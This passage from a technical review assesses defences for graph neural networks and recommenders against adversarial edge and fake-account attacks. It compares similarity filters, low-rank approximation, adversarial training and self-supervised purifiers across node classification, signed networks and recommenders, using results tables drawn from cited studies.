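GCN-SVD took three days, because the gradient of a low-rank approximation is unstable. The solution was to estimate in advance how much of each new edge the approximation would keep. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the main eigenvectors of the clean adjacency matrix and $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^\top$, the estimate for an edge between $i$ and $j$ is

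$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii} + P_{jj}).$$

If $P_{ii}$ is 0.9 for one node and 0.1 for all the others, a new edge to that node keeps about half its weight, while an edge between two other nodes keeps a tenth. The attacker then concentrates on edges that keep more of their weight, and the most effective ones led to nodes with many neighbours.

Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, presumably because a filter that only removes or down-weights edges cannot restore a missing one. Attacking Pro-GNN required the most improvisation. Changes computed on one trained copy worked only if the victim model used the same random starting weights, so the attacker had to optimise against several copies at once.

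Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised results across attack budgets by measuring the area between a model's accuracy under attack and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Once a model's accuracy falls below that network's, a defender would do better to discard the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve. On average, these scores were 40 per cent lower under adaptive attacks than under the control attacks. Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage, and only in some settings. GCN-SVD's accuracy fell below 24 per cent with an attack budget of 2 per cent of the edges.

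These experiments covered two small citation networks, Citeseer and one that the paper calls Cora ML. The second has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, far fewer than Cora-ML usually has, and is probably the largest connected part of Cora.

Given these results, a defence that fails on signed networks under an adaptive attack may have failed in any setting, so the failure is weak evidence that it doesn't transfer. Balance learning is a clearer case of failure to transfer, because it failed against an attack that took no account of it, and structure learning does seem to protect node classifiers in that kind of test. Success against standard attacks shows only that a defence works as well in the new setting as it appeared to work in the old one.

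### Missing and random features

Graph contrastive learning usually runs on the same citation networks and features as node classification. Linked papers resemble each other, and CLGA, like Metattack, mostly adds edges between papers that share little vocabulary. Feature-based defences should therefore carry over with little change. GCHS, for example, uses the same feature penalty as Pro-GNN but replaces the classification loss with a contrastive one. Feature-based defences also remain vulnerable to attackers who know the filter.

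The standard signed datasets have no features, so Zhou and colleagues gave each node a random vector of 64 numbers. If these numbers come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine similarity between two nodes averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.125. GNNGuard's threshold of 0.1 would remove about 79 per cent of links in the first layer, whether their signs were true or false. The condition about clean data fails here because similarity contains no information about who trusts whom.

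Random features also undermine the training strategies that Ai and colleagues propose. They argue that a poisoned graph does most of its harm when the model learns from it together with the original features, so one of their remedies is to train on features alone first and add the edges later. With 20 per cent of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, this raised GCN-Jaccard's accuracy from 75.2 to 80.0 per cent, and a version that adds the edges gradually raised it to 81.2. The first stage would have nothing to learn on a signed network with random features, or in a recommender such as LightGCN, which has no features.

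### Links between unlike nodes

Even with good features, a similarity filter would flag many negative links as suspicious, because distrust often joins people who differ. On Bitcoin-Alpha, where only 6 per cent of links are negative, the filter could remove much of the evidence about distrust. Pro-GNN would remove all of it, because it forces every entry of $S$ to lie between 0 and 1, which turns each −1 into 0.

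A defender could change the rule to look for positive links between dissimilar people and negative links between similar ones. But deleting a link would not correct its sign, and the false sign would remain in the training labels unless the defender deleted it there too.

Some unsigned graphs also link mostly unlike nodes, so they offer indirect evidence of how filters behave there. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *GJDNet*. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin have only 183 to 251 nodes each, while Actor has 7,600. The study found that attacks tend to reverse whatever linking pattern a graph has, so where unlike nodes usually link, the attacker joins like ones. These new edges can pass a filter that flags edges between dissimilar nodes.

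The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after an attack called Min-Max changed 25 per cent of the edges:

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 82.7 → 74.1 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 35.4 → 31.1 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 49.4 → 41.7 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 47.5 → 41.1 | 45.1 → 42.0 |
| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 28.2 → 26.0 | 27.6 → 25.4 |

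On all four graphs that link unlike nodes, GCN-Jaccard remained more accurate than the GCN after the attack but lost between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much accuracy. It was also more accurate before the attack, probably because many of the genuine edges it deletes are misleading. Its larger loss fits the idea that the new edges pass the filter, although Cui and colleagues did not count how many did. On Cora, where the filter's assumption holds, neither defence was more than 0.4 percentage points better than the GCN after the attack, so this is another case where the defences hardly worked to begin with. The paper does not describe the attack as adapted to each defence.

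GJDNet, the model that Cui and colleagues propose, compares each neighbour's similarity to a node with what is typical for that node, and filters out neighbours that are much less or much more similar than usual. It filters separately in several learned subspaces, so a neighbour can count in one and not in another.

With 5 per cent of edges changed, removing GJDNet's filter lowered accuracy from 64.9 to 53.5 per cent on Texas but only from 85.5 to 83.5 per cent on Cora. There is no such comparison on clean graphs, so the filter may improve accuracy in general rather than resist attacks. GJDNet was the most accurate of ten models on all four graphs that link unlike nodes. On PubMed with 25 per cent of edges changed, however, it scored 68.0 per cent, while SimPGCN, which also links nodes by their features, scored 77.1 per cent.

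A filter of this kind might suit signed networks. Their signs already mark which links are meant to join unlike people, information that Texas and Cornell lack, so the model could learn what is typical for each sign separately. Cui and colleagues tested only unsigned graphs.

### Low rank in signed networks and recommenders

Low-rank approximation looks like a better candidate for signed networks because it needs no features, but it can fail to undo an attack on balance, which need not change the rank. In the earlier example, four people all trusted one another until an attacker changed Ann–Bob and Carol–Dan to distrust. The singular values of the signed adjacency matrix are 3, 1, 1 and 1 both before and after the attack. Keeping only the largest gives the two false links a weight of −0.75 and the other four a weight of 0.75, so every sign stays as the attacker left it.

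The same thing happens in any group where every pair of members is linked. If an attack unbalances every triangle, the result is a balanced network with all its signs reversed, and reversing all the signs leaves the singular values unchanged. Real networks are sparse and balance-attack leaves some triangles balanced, so the singular values would not match exactly. Even so, the condition that the attack must disturb the property can clearly fail here.

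The assumption about clean data is a good one for recommenders, because a few patterns of taste explain much of what people choose. This is why matrix factorisation works. However, fake accounts can also form a pattern.

In a table of ones and zeros, the squared singular values add up to the number of ones. DouBan has 2,831 users and 805,611 interactions, so its root-mean-square singular value is about 17. If an attacker adds 28 fake accounts that all choose the same 284 items, their interactions alone form a block with a single non-zero singular value of $\sqrt{28 \times 284}$, or about 89. A low-rank approximation would tend to keep such a strong pattern. If the accounts share only ten target items and otherwise differ, the shared block has a singular value of about 17, and the approximation is more likely to remove it.

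An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore make the accounts more alike, but the provider might then notice the copies. SIM applies the same idea to trained item embeddings instead of the purchase table.

### Edges between users and items

Similarity filters have a more basic problem in recommenders because each edge joins a user to an item, and the two seldom have features in common. For example, a film may have a genre and a user an age, but a filter cannot count the overlap between them.

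Because a recommender puts users and items in the same space, a filter can compare their learned embeddings instead of their features. However, the model predicts purchases from this same similarity, so the filter discards the purchases that are hardest for the model to predict, including a genuine user's more unusual choices. GraphRfi has much the same problem when it treats unpredictable ratings as a sign of fraud.

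Poisoning makes it harder to detect false edges by the distance between embeddings. If only fake accounts chose an item, training will place its embedding close to theirs, and the false edges will look normal. A 2023 study of graph-based collaborative filtering reduced the weight of edges between distant embeddings, but it avoided this problem by testing a model that it did not retrain.

### Adversarial training

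Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, partly because it assumes the initial graph is clean. On a poisoned graph it might reinforce the attack, as the results for ARIEL suggest.

They also doubted whether adversarial training accounts for the gains that papers attribute to it. Many of these papers combine it with self-training, in which one model predicts the missing labels and a second trains on those predictions. We can check this against Lee and Park's results in the table, which gives percentage accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD, run as an adaptive evasion attack. The last column is for GPR-GAE, a purifier described below.

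| Classifier | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training | Ordinary training with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 61.3 |
| GAT | 21.4 | 24.8 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| GPRGNN | 33.1 | 36.8 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| APPNP | 32.6 | 37.7 | 37.8 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training added nothing for the GCN and APPNP, whose whole gain came from self-training. It added 14 points for GAT, which learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour, and 12 for GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. Adversarial training therefore seems to need a model that can learn to rely less on harmful edges. The test was also severe, because changes equal to roughly 5 per cent of all edges were aimed at only a tenth of the nodes.

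In recommenders, adversarial training usually changes the embeddings instead of the edges. Adversarial Personalized Ranking, or APR, which Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced in 2018, minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \delta),$$

where $L$ is the ranking loss and $\delta$ is a small shift in the user and item vectors. At each step, APR finds the shift that spoils the ranking most and trains the model to rank items correctly in spite of it. This takes far less computation than searching for harmful edges.

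A defence against small shifts in item vectors may also stop fake users if their purchases have a similarly small effect. This may be true for a popular item, because a few false purchases barely move a vector shaped by thousands of genuine ones. But promotion attacks usually choose unpopular items. If only fake accounts have chosen an item, they determine almost its whole vector, and there is little reason to expect the defence to help.

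Vulnerability-aware Adversarial Training (VAT), a later method, deals with fake users more directly. It assumes that users are more vulnerable to poisoned data when the model fits their history more closely, so it applies larger shifts to those users' vectors. This should protect them while doing less harm to everyone else's recommendations. Like APR, however, VAT trains on the data the provider already has, including the fake accounts.

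Adversarial training for signed networks would mean training on the most harmful sign flips. The defender would have to flip signs in the input graph but keep the original signs as the training labels, or else the model would learn to predict the flipped signs.

### Self-supervised purifiers for node classifiers

Label-free training has also been used in the other direction, to protect classifiers that need labels. STABLE (2022) is an early example. According to *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks* (2024), STABLE makes altered copies of the graph by linking similar nodes and by changing edges to imitate an attack. It then compares all the nodes and keeps only the edges with the highest similarity.

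*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) finds that removing edges keeps STABLE well short of its potential. As STABLE removes more edges, a larger share of those left are genuine, but it also removes many genuine edges that would help the classifier. EdgePruner has the same problem on contrastive models. STABLE also trains slowly, at about an eighteenth of the speed of a GCN as measured by Ai and colleagues.

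Lee and Park's GPR-GAE learns to recognise false edges directly:

1. Take a clean training graph and add random false edges, 1.5 for every genuine one.
2. Hide a fifth of all the edges and give the rest random weights.
3. Train the purifier to predict which edges, hidden ones included, belong to the original graph.
4. At test time, replace each edge's weight with the predicted probability that it is genuine, and repeat up to five times.
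5. Give the weighted graph to an ordinary classifier.

The purifier describes each node by eight vectors, which combine information from up to seven steps away. The weight for each distance can be negative, so a vector can emphasise how a node differs from its neighbours. This should make false edges easier to distinguish from real ones than in a GCN, which always averages information from the two nodes an edge connects.

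Random changes to the graph during training did little to help the contrastive models that Guerranti and colleagues tested, but they evidently help GPR-GAE. One likely reason is that the training tasks differ. A contrastive model such as GRACE is trained mostly on graphs with edges removed and learns to ignore the removals, while GPR-GAE is trained on graphs with many false edges added and has to identify them.

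In the test in the table, a GCN kept 61.3 per cent accuracy with GPR-GAE and 29.3 per cent without it. Its accuracy on the clean graph was 79.4 per cent in both cases. Lee and Park adapted the attack to the purifier and tried eight loss functions to find the strongest, which is better evidence than most defences have. But every attack they report relies on gradients, and repeated purification may make gradients less reliable. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend also trying attacks that do not need gradients, as an early check for obvious weaknesses.

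The comparison with older purifiers is less informative, because Lee and Park used attacks computed on an undefended GCN. At the largest budget on PubMed, GPR-GAE scored 72.0 per cent, GCN-SVD 61.4, GCN-Jaccard 36.0 and the undefended GCN 24.1. Lee and Park explain that the older methods make all-or-nothing decisions about edges, which prevents a direct gradient attack. But Mujkanovic and colleagues had already attacked GCN-Jaccard with ordinary gradients and found a workaround for GCN-SVD. On smaller graphs, an adaptive attack overturned good results like GCN-SVD's.

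All of these GPR-GAE results concern evasion. The purifier needs a clean graph to learn from, because on a poisoned one it would learn to restore the attacker's edges along with the genuine ones. This limits its use in the other settings, where a provider can rarely be sure any of its data is clean, since anyone can register an account with a recommender or rate a stranger on a trading site. A version for signed networks would also need a different task, such as detecting flipped signs, because flipping a sign adds no false edge to find.

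### Where each kind of defence has been tried

In the table, "direct" means researchers tested the method in the setting it was made for, and "adapted" means they tested a related method that changes the idea to fit the new setting. "Standard" attacks are designed without considering the defence. A dash means a test may or may not exist.

| Defence | Node classification | Contrastive learning | Signed networks | Recommenders |
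|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing edges between dissimilar nodes | Direct; adaptive attacks | Adapted in EdgePruner; one mild adaptive attack | – | Adapted to embedding distance; standard evasion attacks |
| Low-rank approximation | Direct; adaptive attacks | – | – | Adapted in SIM; standard attacks |
| Learning a cleaner graph | Direct; adaptive attacks | Adapted in GCHS; standard attacks | Adapted in balance learning and BA-SGCL; standard attacks | – |
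| Adversarial training | Direct; adaptive evasion attacks | Adapted in GROC and ARIEL; standard attacks | – | Adapted in APR and VAT; no adaptive poisoning test known |
| Self-supervised purifier | Direct; adaptive evasion attacks | Adapted in a two-stage defence using DGI; standard attacks | – | – |
| Voting with a certificate | Direct; covers every attack within the budget | Adapted in RES; covers added edges after training | – | Adapted in PORE; covers fake users but not item promotion |
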